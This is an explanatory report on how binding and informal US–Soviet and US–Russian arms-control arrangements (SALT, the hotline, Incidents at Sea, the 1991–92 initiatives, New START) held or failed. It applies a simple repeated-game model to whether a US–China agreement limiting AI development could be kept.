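Events soon gave him some support. In October 1972, the month the agreement took effect, a CIA representative confirmed to a White House panel that a big new Soviet missile existed. But officials disagreed about how much it mattered. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought a Soviet first strike on US land-based missiles was extremely unlikely, and the Air Force thought others had exaggerated the danger.

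According to a *Baltimore Sun* editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972), the White House supported Jackson's demand for equality after he dropped a proposal that threatened to end the agreement if the Soviets pursued a huge weapons build-up. The editorial also pointed out that it was inconsistent for the administration to accept equal numbers as a goal for the next treaty while the Pentagon was asking for more accurate warheads to preserve "technological superiority."

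The amendment was legally only a request. Jackson had influence mainly because the administration planned to submit the next agreement as a treaty, which would need the votes of two thirds of the Senate. The OSD Historical Office says senior officials saw him as the key senator. Nixon let him choose the Joint Chiefs' representative on the negotiating team, Lieutenant General Edward Rowny. Rowny stayed until 1979, then retired and campaigned against the treaty the team had negotiated.

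Approval by simple majority therefore postponed the need to win two thirds of the Senate, and Nixon had to make concessions before the next negotiation began. Submitting the Interim Agreement as a treaty might not have prevented the amendment, because senators can attach conditions to a treaty by simple majority. But a treaty with no successor planned would have given Jackson much less influence over later talks.

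When the SALT II talks opened in Geneva in November 1972, the United States asked for equal totals of missile launchers and heavy bombers. US officials considered setting the limit at the American level of about 2,200, the Soviet level of about 2,500, or around 1,500. Kissinger thought the Soviet level would be easiest to negotiate but doubted that Congress would pay for the extra American weapons.

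Kissinger was still willing to consider unequal numbers. In August 1974 he asked Defense Secretary James Schlesinger about offering the Soviets more launchers overall in exchange for an American lead in missiles with multiple warheads. Schlesinger dismissed the idea because he thought those warheads were of little use without accuracy and "throw weight", the total load a missile can carry.

President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev settled on equal totals at Vladivostok that November. A history from the Aerospace Corporation (2021) gives the limits as 2,400 launchers and bombers for each side, of which 1,320 could carry multiple warheads. This met Jackson's demand for equality, but the overall ceiling was about 200 above the American level of 1972. Equal totals also left in place the Soviet advantage in throw weight, which Schlesinger considered the greater danger.

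In 1979, Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty, which kept equal ceilings. The Senate never voted on it, but both countries observed its main limits for several years.

### What happened when the agreement expired

The Interim Agreement expired on 3 October 1977, before SALT II was ready. Five months earlier, the two governments were still discussing how many documents the new deal should contain. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that Secretary of State Cyrus Vance accepted a Soviet proposal for a treaty with a protocol instead of another interim agreement.

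Shortly before the expiry date, each government announced that it intended to stay within the old limits while talks continued, provided the other did the same. These were parallel unilateral statements, and the two countries signed no joint text. Neither legislature had to vote, and after the expiry date either country could begin a new silo without breaking the Interim Agreement.

A month later, Vance told senators in a closed hearing that the outlines of a new agreement were in sight. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978), he said it would set equal totals below the Vladivostok level and require the Soviets to dismantle about 300 launchers and bombers. Both governments therefore had a practical reason to wait, since a new round of construction could have ruined a deal they expected to finish soon.

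The nonbinding statements of 1977 also relied on the ABM Treaty, which the Senate had approved by 88 votes to two and which remained legally binding. The treaty prohibited interference with the satellites that each side used to verify it, and the same satellites could watch offensive missiles. It also kept the Standing Consultative Commission in existence.

In 1972 the US delegation warned that failure to agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years could justify leaving the ABM Treaty. The deadline passed in 1977 without an agreement, but the United States stayed in the treaty until 2002. The warning may still have encouraged the Soviets to keep negotiating.

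The idea of parallel restraint returned in 2013, when many observers suggested that the United States reduce its nuclear forces alongside Russia without negotiating a new treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Next Steps in Nuclear Arms Control with Russia* reports that this possibility concerned many members of Congress.

### Is SALT I a precedent for an AI agreement?

SALT I is a poor precedent for avoiding the legislature. Both houses of Congress debated and approved the Interim Agreement, and Nixon (1972), in *Remarks on Signing a Joint Resolution Approving the Interim Agreement*, called it a "cooperative venture" with Congress. He also called it an "executive agreement", which can sound as though he had acted alone. The agreement was legally binding, and it depended on a treaty that needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

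The SALT I Interim Agreement is a better precedent for a temporary AI agreement that Congress approves by joint resolution. The 1972 freeze was workable because the commitment was short, it covered objects that each side could count from a distance, and the two governments had agreed to negotiate a fuller treaty. An AI agreement would need all three features for the comparison to be fair.

For AI, the closest equivalent to a missile silo is probably a very large data centre. It takes months to build, uses a lot of electricity and is hard to hide from satellites. The United States and China could agree, for example, not to start building data centres above a certain power capacity for two years. A limit on the number of advanced AI models would be much harder to verify by satellite, because a trained model is a set of files that its owner can copy and move.

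A freeze on data centres would also leave a gap like the one in SALT I. The 1972 agreement limited launchers, so both countries could increase their firepower by putting more warheads on each missile. Under a freeze on buildings, AI developers could install better chips or find more efficient training methods. The agreement would have to expire soon enough for negotiators to revise it before such improvements made the limit meaningless, and a five-year term would probably be too long.

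An informal understanding between presidents resembles the parallel statements of 1977 more than the agreement of 1972. But the 1977 statements continued rules that both countries had already followed for five years. A first understanding on AI would have to define what it restricted and how each side could check compliance, with no existing treaty to support it.

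## Why would a rival keep a promise that no law enforces?

A government may keep a nonbinding promise to a rival because it prefers mutual restraint to open competition and expects that cheating would end the rival's cooperation. The 1977 statements on strategic arms relied on this expectation, since each government promised to stay within the old limits only while the other did. Most arms treaties between great powers depend on it too, because no court or police force can make a nuclear power comply.

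### What governments gain by staying informal

Treaties are slow to make, hard to keep secret and awkward to leave. The political scientist Charles Lipson argues in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991) that governments choose informal agreements to avoid these constraints as well as ratification.

An informal agreement can save less time than it seems to. Lipson cites Kenneth Adelman, a US arms control official, who said the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 took eight years and SALT II took seven. Bargaining took most of that time. SALT I took more than two years to negotiate, but the Interim Agreement entered into force only about four months after it was signed. An informal version of the same text would have saved those four months. To save years, the two governments would also have had to accept a vaguer text.

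Vague agreements also carry risks, because they can hide disagreement. The declaration on US–Soviet relations that Nixon and Brezhnev signed in 1972 seemed to show that the United States accepted the Soviet view of peaceful coexistence, which it did not. The political scientist Alexander George called the declaration a "pseudoagreement".

Secrecy helps when a concession would embarrass a government at home, but a secret promise cannot reassure a sceptical legislature. In the early Cold War, the State Department tried to persuade Congress that Western European governments were supporting the embargo on the Soviet bloc. Members of Congress distrusted these private assurances and passed their own law on the embargo in 1951. A president who told Congress that China had privately agreed to limit its AI programme could expect a similar reaction.

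A government that is unsure how a deal will turn out may like being able to leave it easily. But easy exit also lets unrelated disputes disrupt the deal. Lipson notes that the Chinese government's violent suppression of protests in 1989 blocked prisoner exchanges that rested on informal arrangements. A treaty with its own rules might have kept the exchanges separate from the wider dispute.

The support for these explanations comes mostly from individual cases. Koremenos (2011) wrote that, as far as she knew, nobody had tested Lipson's ideas systematically.

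### Legal form, depth and verification

Scholars often call binding commitments "hard law" and nonbinding ones "soft law", but a commitment can be hard in one respect and soft in another. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, distinguishes an agreement's legal form from its depth and its monitoring arrangements. Depth is how far the agreement requires governments to go beyond what they were already doing.

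A legally binding agreement can require little new of its parties. The US–Russian arms treaty of 2002, for example, codified reductions that Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin had already announced. But the Basel standards on bank capital, which have no legal force, set detailed rules that many countries have put into practice.

Governments can trade off an agreement's legal force, the strictness of its limits and its provisions for inspection. A government that would reject a binding limit with inspections might accept the same limit as a political commitment, or sign a binding text with a looser limit. A nonbinding cap on the size of AI training runs, if each side could check the other's compliance, might restrain both more than a binding duty to "promote responsible development".

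Verdier (2015), in *The dilemma of informal governance with outside option as solution*, reports that states generally comply more with binding agreements, although nonbinding ones may be more ambitious. This is weak evidence that legal force causes compliance, because governments may save binding agreements for promises they already intend to keep.

### Ratification as a signal

Presidents still submit treaties to the Senate even though informal agreements are more convenient. Martin (2003), in *The President and International Commitments*, argues that the difficulty of the process makes it useful. A president who spends months winning two thirds of the Senate shows other governments that the United States means to comply, because a president who planned to cheat would be less willing to make that effort. Martin's model predicts that presidents will use treaties for the agreements that bring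 the largest benefits.

Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, borrows two terms from the political scientist James Fearon to explain how institutions can make promises credible. A government "sinks costs" when it uses resources it cannot recover, such as the votes and time needed for ratification. It "ties its hands" when it ensures that breaking the promise later will hurt it, for instance by making a public pledge that opponents can hold against it.

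Verdier argues that informal agreements lack both devices, so a cooperative government cannot easily tell whether its partner plans to cheat. But even without ratification, a government can signal that it intends to comply by making a concession that a cheater would be reluctant to make. It could, for example, stop building a data centre or admit foreign inspectors before the other side does anything in return.

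Martin's argument is also less useful when a treaty can't be ratified. Suppose no president could get 67 Senate votes for an AI agreement with China. An honest president and a dishonest one would then both choose an informal understanding, so Beijing would learn little about US intentions from that choice. Washington would also learn little from Chinese ratification, because Xi can expect the Standing Committee to approve whatever he sends it.

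A signal of the current president's intentions may also be no guide to the next president's. Opinio Juris' *Creating Strong International Commitments* (2008) argues for congressional-executive agreements on this ground. If a president withdraws from a treaty, its direct effect in US law ends, but the legislation behind a congressional-executive agreement has its own legal force.

### Why treaties depend on retaliation too

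A treaty gives an injured state a legal claim, but the legal scholar Andrew Guzman notes that international law has few ways to enforce commitments. According to Verdier, states uphold binding agreements through the threat of mutual retaliation. If one country exceeds an arms limit, the other can stop observing it, whether the limit comes from a treaty or a joint statement.

A promise in formal language still needs this threat behind it. In 1975 Iraq and Iran agreed in a treaty that their frontiers would be "inviolable, permanent and final", and Saddam Hussein later declared it void. Lipson thinks such a breach does the offender lasting harm, because other governments become unwilling to make similar agreements with it. That harm matters most to a government that needs another deal. In the nineteenth century, governments that had defaulted on foreign loans moved to settle those debts when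 they wanted to borrow again.

Treaties put more of a country's reputation at stake than informal agreements do. They can also give the injured state a legal basis for retaliating, which Verdier says informal agreements lack. This matters if the retaliation would otherwise be unlawful, such as a tariff that breaks a trade agreement. It matters less for a mutual limit on AI, because a government needs no legal justification to resume work it had made only a political promise to suspend.

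The larger advantage of a formal text may be precision. Retaliation can deter cheating only if both sides know what counts as cheating. They also need to know how much retaliation is fair, or they may keep punishing each other indefinitely. Verdier gives the example of the Proliferation Security Initiative, a nonbinding statement on intercepting shipments of weapons of mass destruction. The United States and Russia seemed to agree that Iran and North Korea should not receive such weapons, but the participants had not clearly settled what to do about shipments to Pakistan or Syria. Treaties can be equally vague, but informal texts are often less precise.

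### A model of mutual restraint

A simple repeated game shows when a promise can survive on retaliation alone. Suppose two governments each promise to limit some form of AI development. In every period, each government receives one of four payoffs:

- R if both keep the promise;
- T if it cheats while its rival keeps the promise;
- P if neither keeps it;
- S if it keeps the promise while its rival cheats.

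A government does best by cheating while its rival keeps the promise (T), next best when both keep it (R), worse when both compete openly (P), and worst when it keeps the promise while the rival cheats (S). This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side is tempted to cheat even though both do better if neither does. The calculation leaves out S because it covers only whether a government would gain by cheating on a rival that keeps the promise until it discovers the cheating.

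The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next period, so a low d means an impatient government. In any period, a change of government ends the understanding with probability q. The rival discovers cheating after k periods, and restraint then ends for good.

Both governments receive P in every period after the understanding ends, so it is easiest to count only what each gains above P while the understanding lasts. A gain in the next period is worth s = d(1 − q) times the same gain now, because the government discounts the future by a factor of d and the understanding survives with probability 1 − q.

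A government that keeps the promise gains R − P in each period that the understanding survives. The total is

(R − P)(1 + s + s² + …) = (R − P)/(1 − s).

A cheating government gains the larger amount, T − P, but only for k periods. Its total is

(T − P)(1 + s + … + s^(k−1)) = (T − P)(1 − s^k)/(1 − s).

The promise holds if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − s leaves

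R − P ≥ (T − P)(1 − s^k),

and rearranging gives

[d(1 − q)]^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The right side measures the temptation to cheat. The left side shrinks when the government is more impatient, turnover is more likely, or cheating is easier to hide.

This example uses T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the payoffs from an AI agreement. The right side is then 2/4, or 0.5. The table shows the total gain above P from each choice.

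| Choice | No risk of turnover (q = 0) | 10% risk per period (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | 20.0 | 10.5 |
| Cheat, hidden for 3 periods | 10.8 | 9.9 |
| Cheat, hidden for 4 periods | 13.8 | 12.0 |
| Cheat, hidden for 6 periods | 18.7 | 15.1 |
| Cheat, hidden for 7 periods | 20.9 | 16.2 |

With no risk of turnover, the promise holds if cheating can stay hidden for up to six periods, but fails at seven. With a 10% risk, it holds only up to three. The limit falls by half because, in this example, the risk of turnover reduces the value of the future by as much as the government's own impatience does (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81).

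### What detection and turnover do

Faster detection shortens the time in which a country can benefit from cheating. This helps explain why the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to limit missile silos, which satellites could photograph during construction. Lipson notes that both were more cautious about treaties on chemical and biological weapons, whose production is much harder to detect. *Information and International Agreements* (Raustiala 2010) likewise describes a lack of information about performance as a major barrier to cooperation. For an AI limit, how quickly either side could discover a secret training run could therefore matter more than whether the text uses "shall" or "intends to".

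Political turnover can weaken a promise in both countries even if only one of them holds competitive elections. Xi does not face an election, but he may expect the next US president to abandon an understanding, which would give him less to lose by cheating now. A crisis over Taiwan could have the same effect, because it too could end the arrangement before the benefits of restraint accumulate.

The payoffs also matter. If cheating brought only 4 instead of 5, the promise would survive up to ten hidden periods with no turnover. Shallow promises are easier to keep because cheating on them gains less. If both governments believed that an unrestrained AI race would be disastrous, and set P at −5 with the other original numbers unchanged, the promise would survive up to fifteen hidden periods. Persuading a rival that a race is dangerous for everyone could therefore improve compliance as much as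 better detection would.

Legal form can change each of these quantities. A treaty that provides for inspectors may shorten the time cheating stays hidden, a statute may make it harder for a new president to leave the agreement, and a public pledge may make cheating less rewarding by adding harm to the cheater's reputation. If a treaty did none of these things, the model would give the same result with or without it.

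In the model, one discovery of cheating ends restraint for good, but governments often protest, bargain or respond in proportion first. In 1985 President Ronald Reagan accused the Soviet Union of violating SALT II and reserved a right to respond proportionately, but he did not abandon the limits at once. A milder response protects an agreement from a false alarm or a minor breach, but it also deters cheating less. The model also treats the risk of turnover as constant, whereas US elections fall on known dates and the temptation to cheat may rise as one approaches.

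Verdier is more pessimistic about informal cooperation between rivals. In his model, it can survive if a country that suspects cheating can turn to another partner. He finds that great powers used informal security arrangements more freely when alliances were loose, as in the nineteenth-century Concert of Europe and after the Cold War. If the United States and China are each other's only serious competitor in advanced AI, neither can replace the other with a more reliable partner, so they would have to rely on the threat to resume competition.

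### When one side could win outright

That threat is useless if cheating can win the competition before the other side responds. In the model, there is always a later period in which to punish. But if a government secretly built an AI system that gave it a decisive and permanent military advantage, its rival would find out too late to impose any serious penalty. The cheating government would continue to receive at least T and would never fall back to P.

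This is like letting k grow without limit. The left side of the condition falls towards zero while the right side stays above zero, because T is greater than R, so the promise fails however patient the two governments are.

Even a modest chance of a decisive lead can make cheating attractive. In the earlier example with no turnover, suppose a decisive lead would yield 5 in every later period. If cheating could stay hidden for six periods, a 6% chance of gaining such a lead by the time of discovery would make cheating better than restraint. If the rival could detect cheating after three periods, the chance would have to be about 31%. Early detection helps, but only if it comes while the rival can still catch up or stop the project.

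Lipson describes a similar limit on promises between allies. He argues that when war is close, governments care mainly about what they stand to gain or lose immediately, whatever they have signed. In 1906 the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, wrote that if Britain failed to support France in a war, "the French will never forgive us", but he also called the prospect of joining a European war horrible. He cared about Britain's reputation but could not treat it as more important than the war.

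A promise may fail if leaders believe that AI could give one country a decisive lead, even though it is uncertain whether it could. A government that fears its rival is about to win has a reason to break the promise first. An informal understanding is therefore least reliable where it would restrain the most powerful systems. It is more likely to hold where cheating brings little advantage, as with a promise to keep a person in charge of nuclear launch when neither government wants to hand that decision to a machine.

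## Have security arrangements held when no legislature approved them?

Several security arrangements between Washington and Moscow lasted for years without a vote in any legislature. They held best where each side could see what the other was doing and had little to gain by cheating. But the United States abandoned one set of nuclear ceilings after seven years, and in 2026 it turned down a Russian offer to keep another in place.

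| Promise | Form | How each side could check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove US Jupiter missiles from Turkey, 1962 | Secret spoken understanding | The missiles stood above ground | The United States removed them by April 1963 |
| Keep a direct line open, 1963 | Executive agreement | Regular test messages | Leaders used it in several crises |
| Avoid dangerous conduct at sea, 1972 | Executive agreement | Crews saw breaches themselves | It outlasted the Soviet Union |
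| Hold no nuclear test above 150 kilotons, 1976 | Signed treaty and matching political commitments | Seismometers | The limit became binding in 1990 |
| Stay within the SALT II ceilings, 1979 | Signed treaty and matching political commitments | Satellites and missile-test signals | The United States exceeded a ceiling in 1986 |
| Cut tactical nuclear weapons, 1991–92 | Parallel unilateral statements | Almost no means | Deep cuts, but an uncertain Russian total |
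| Keep the New START limits after expiry, 2025 | Russian offer | Each side's own intelligence | The United States did not accept |

### The hotline and the rules at sea

The United States and the Soviet Union took about six months to agree on the hotline. Miller (2020) recounts that the United States proposed a direct line on 12 December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet Union accepted the idea the following April, and the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on 20 June 1963. Both had already included such a line in their much larger disarmament plans, which were making no progress. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two governments moved the subject into bilateral talks instead.

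The two governments tested the hotline every day, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, so neither could let it fail without the other noticing. They first used it in an international crisis in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged 19 messages, according to a former White House official cited by KSL, a Utah broadcaster. After Israel attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, Johnson used the hotline to reassure Kosygin about the US ships rushing to the scene. *In Case of Emergency*, an article on History.com, describes how Nixon and Brezhnev used it during the 1971 conflict between India and Pakistan and the 1973 Middle East war.

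In *The Soviet Use of the Hotline in the Six Day War*, Simon and Simon conclude that the hotline is a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis, and that it works less well when ordinary diplomacy cannot keep up with it. Keeping the line open also didn't require either government to give up a weapon or a policy, so the hotline's survival is little evidence of whether a more demanding promise would last.

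The Incidents at Sea Agreement required more, because it restricted what naval officers could do. During the 1960s, Soviet and American ships bumped each other and staged mock attacks. On 25 May 1968, a Soviet bomber flying close to the aircraft carrier USS *Essex* crashed into the sea, killing the bomber's crew. Exactly four years later, the US Navy secretary, John Warner, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow, and it took effect at once. It prohibited simulated attacks and required ships to keep clear of each other. The navies also had to give advance notice of dangerous activities and meet every year.

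Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, reports that incidents between American and Soviet forces at sea fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Relations between the two countries were improving at the time, so the agreement may not account for the whole drop. But in 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Middle East war without a serious incident.

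The agreement also kept working when relations were bad. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy complained of eight incidents around the USS *Harlan County*, which was observing Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the head of the Navy considered postponing the annual review in protest. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the review existed to deal with violations, and the American delegation went to Moscow in May. The Soviet officers kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan, and the Americans declined the lavish entertainment of earlier years.

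In September 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the procedure in the agreement. According to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began With a Lie* (2016), the commander of the US Pacific Fleet recalled telling the Soviets to "cut it out" and said that they did. This is better evidence than the fall in incidents during the 1970s, because the Soviet Navy changed its behaviour after a specific complaint, at one of the worst moments of the Cold War.

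The agreement covered only the high seas, and in 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships sailing through waters the Soviet Union claimed off Crimea. It also covered only the two countries' armed forces. Pedrozo opposed a similar agreement with China partly because Chinese fishing boats, cargo ships and law-enforcement vessels had done most of the harassing there. A promise between governments about technology that private companies operate could similarly fail to cover those companies.

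In a later executive agreement, from 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles. Alberque and colleagues found that the agreement was still working in 2026. More ambitious plans for a joint centre to exchange launch data failed because of disputes over missile defence and a lack of trust. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries have lasted longer than broad and intrusive ones.

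### SALT II without ratification

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside, but both governments said they would observe its limits. A state that has signed a treaty has a general duty not to defeat its purpose before ratification, but the limits themselves were not binding, and the Reagan administration described observing them as a political commitment. In 1982 President Reagan said the United States would not undercut the treaty as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint.

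Reagan had long criticised SALT II, mainly because its ceilings on launchers for missiles with several warheads were higher than the number either side had when the treaty was signed (Reagan, 1986, *Statement on Soviet and United States Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*). This raises doubts about how much the treaty restrained either side.

| Launchers for missiles with several warheads | United States, 1979 | Soviet Union, 1979 | SALT II ceiling |
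|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based | 550 | About 600 | 820 |
| Land-based and submarine-based | About 1,050 | About 750 | 1,200 |

Reagan said that by 1986 the Soviet Union had built up to within a few launchers of both ceilings, and that the number of warheads on its ballistic missiles had grown from about 7,000 to more than 9,000. The launcher buildup stopped just below the ceilings, which suggests they had some effect. But the Soviet Union may have planned to stop there anyway, since its negotiators had helped choose the numbers.

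The United States dismantled old Poseidon submarines as it equipped more bombers with cruise missiles, to stay within the treaty's combined ceiling of 1,320 on such bombers and launchers for missiles with several warheads. In May 1986 Reagan announced that the treaty would no longer guide US decisions, though he also retired two more submarines, saying that refuelling them would not be worth the money.

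Six months later, his advisers unanimously recommended overhauling two identical submarines, according to *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter) to President Reagan*. Congress had provided money for overhauls, which may explain part of the change, but the timing suggests that the ceiling had also influenced the earlier retirements.

The United States broke the ceiling on 28 November 1986 by deploying its 131st B-52 bomber equipped for cruise missiles. Poindexter recommended that the Pentagon announce the deployment briefly before NATO ministers met in December, and that officials avoid presenting it as a major new decision. The Los Angeles Times reported in *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact* (1986) that both houses of Congress had passed nonbinding resolutions asking Reagan to stay within the limits. It quoted Senator John Chafee, a Republican,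 as saying the administration had "just handed (Moscow) an excuse" to resume the arms race.

Reagan justified the decision by accusing the Soviet Union of cheating. It had deployed the SS-25, which Washington considered a prohibited second new type of long-range missile, and encrypted the signals its missiles sent during tests. Moscow said the SS-25 was a permitted update of an older missile. But the administration also accused the Soviet Union of breaking treaties that the Senate had approved. In the clearest case, ratification had not stopped the Soviet Union from building a radar at Krasnoyarsk that its government admitted in 1989 violated the ABM Treaty.

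SALT II would have expired on 31 December 1985 even if the Senate had approved it, so the United States kept to the ceiling for almost 11 months longer than ratification would have required. In his May announcement, Reagan had also promised that the United States would not deploy more strategic missiles and bombers, or more ballistic missile warheads, than the Soviet Union, provided the threat did not change significantly.

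### The limit on nuclear tests

The two countries also observed an unratified limit on underground nuclear tests. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. From 31 March 1976 it banned underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The Senate did not consent to it until 1990, but in the meantime both governments said they would respect the limit.

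Each country used seismometers to estimate the size of the other's explosions, which was harder than detecting them. Shock waves travelled more efficiently through the hard rock beneath the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan than through the ground in Nevada, so a Soviet test produced a stronger signal than an American test of the same power. An analyst who applied the Nevada scale to a Soviet test would overestimate its power.

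American officials were less certain that the Soviet Union had broken this limit than that it had broken SALT II. A Pentagon paper attached to Poindexter's memorandum says that the Soviet Union "had violated" the SALT agreements, but only that it had "likely violated" the testing treaty. In 1988, scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's site. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and both then ratified the treaty.

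The limit did change what the two countries could test. In 1971 the United States had exploded a weapon of about five megatons under an Alaskan island, more than 30 times the later limit. But the treaty gave both sides 21 months to finish larger tests before the limit began, and it let them keep testing smaller weapons.

### The unilateral cuts of 1991 and 1992

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range weapons meant for use on or near a battlefield. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. In January 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Boris Yeltsin reaffirmed them for Russia and announced further cuts. These parallel unilateral statements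 became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to move quickly. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, report that an armed opposition movement in Azerbaijan had tried to seize Soviet nuclear weapons, and that both governments worried about losing control of other weapons. The United States also had less need for short-range weapons overseas as the Cold War ended. Gorbachev proposed talks on a binding treaty with verification, but the United States was not ready to begin.

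The United States completed its withdrawals in 1992 and finished destroying the weapons in 2003. It eliminated about 2,000 nuclear artillery shells and short-range missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. Estimates of the two countries' combined reductions vary widely. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* says they withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons from service, while Sokov and Potter put the total reduction at 25,000 or more.

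This uncertainty exists mainly because Moscow never said how many weapons it had at the start. Outside estimates for 1991 ranged from 12,000 to nearly 21,700. Russia announced in 2004 that it had cut its tactical arsenal by 75%, which would have left it with between 3,000 and about 5,400 weapons.

The two countries also disagreed about the meaning of "central storage", where both had promised to put some weapons. The United States took it to mean sites far from the bases where troops and ships might use the weapons. Russia took it to mean sites under the Defence Ministry department responsible for nuclear weapons, and some of those sites were at naval bases.

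In October 2004 Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by the pledges and called them a gesture of goodwill. Sokov and Potter think it probably completed the promised reductions two or three years later. This suggests that Russia continued the reductions for reasons other than the pledges. It may have had no use for many of the old weapons and too little money to maintain them.

In 2018 Russia's foreign ministry said the initiatives were still "fully relevant", although they were not legally binding. In 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was stationing tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, a former Soviet republic that had sent all its tactical weapons to Russia by 1992. The United States is developing a new nuclear cruise missile for attack submarines. If the Navy deployed it routinely, that would reverse part of Bush's pledge.

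### The secret trade over missiles in Turkey

The Cuban missile crisis ended partly because of a promise that neither Congress nor the public knew about. On 27 October 1962, Attorney General Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey within four or five months. He said the promise could not be part of a public deal. Dobrynin later brought him a letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that put the understanding in writing, but Kennedy gave it back.

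The United States removed the last of the 15 missiles in April 1963. The Soviet Union could verify the removal because the missiles stood in the open at known sites. They were vulnerable and becoming obsolete, and submarines armed with Polaris missiles could replace them. President John F. Kennedy therefore gave up little of military value, although an open trade could have angered Turkey and hurt him politically at home.

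Kennedy could keep this promise with a single action while he was still in office, so the Soviet Union did not have to trust his successors. But the promise was secret, and senior officials told legislators in early 1963 that there had been no deal. Former Kennedy aides did not publicly confirm the deal until 1982.

### New START and Putin's offer

New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, was an Article II treaty. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. The two sides inspected each other's bases and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026).

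For its last three years, New START worked more like an informal understanding. Russia halted inspections in August 2022, saying that sanctions kept its own inspectors from travelling to the United States, according to TASS's *New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*. In February 2023 it suspended its participation and stopped the required data exchanges. Both governments said they were still observing the numerical limits, but neither could verify this through the treaty's inspections and data exchanges.

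New START allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to its main limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US* reported that President Donald Trump never formally replied. On 5 February 2026, the day the treaty expired, Trump wrote that it was a "badly negotiated deal" that Russia was violating, and called for a new treaty.

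The administration mainly argued that a treaty with Russia alone no longer made sense. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, pointed to Russia's tactical weapons and China's growing arsenal, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). China refused to join the talks because it had about 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia had roughly 4,000 each.

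In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal under which the United States and Russia would do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a replacement for the treaty. The six months would have ended in early August. By then there were no talks, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, and a source told the paper that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. In a joint declaration later in 2026, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised dialogue on nuclear risks, but Ozimek reports no new limits on their arsenals.

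It is hard to tell whether either side has exceeded the old limits. When the treaty expired, experts estimated that each country had about 1,700 deployed strategic warheads. New START's limit was 1,550, but it counted each bomber as one warhead however many weapons it could carry, so the two countries could both have been within it. Experts told Reuters that each country could deploy hundreds more warheads within a couple of years. Satellites cannot count the warheads inside a missile, so a modest increase since February could have gone unnoticed.

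### Did the promises cause the restraint?

In most of these cases, both governments already had reasons to do what they promised. The Jupiter missiles were losing their military value, neither navy wanted a collision to start a war, and both Bush and Gorbachev wanted tactical weapons under firmer control. The promises still affected when and how the two sides acted. Without Robert Kennedy's assurance, the Jupiters might have stayed in Turkey longer, and Gorbachev might not have announced his cuts so soon if Bush had not gone first.

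The Incidents at Sea Agreement probably did the most to change behaviour. It gave officers specific rules, and the other side usually saw a breach as it happened. The annual meetings also led both sides to make changes. US Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that some Soviet harassment had stopped after the Americans raised it, and that the US Navy had changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained.

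The tactical weapons cuts show that governments can keep a promise that nobody can verify. But without verification, it was hard for Russia to prove it had complied. In 2005 the State Department was still complaining that Moscow had not reported the status of several types of weapon. A president who wanted Congress to trust a similar promise would have little evidence to offer, even if the other side were keeping it.

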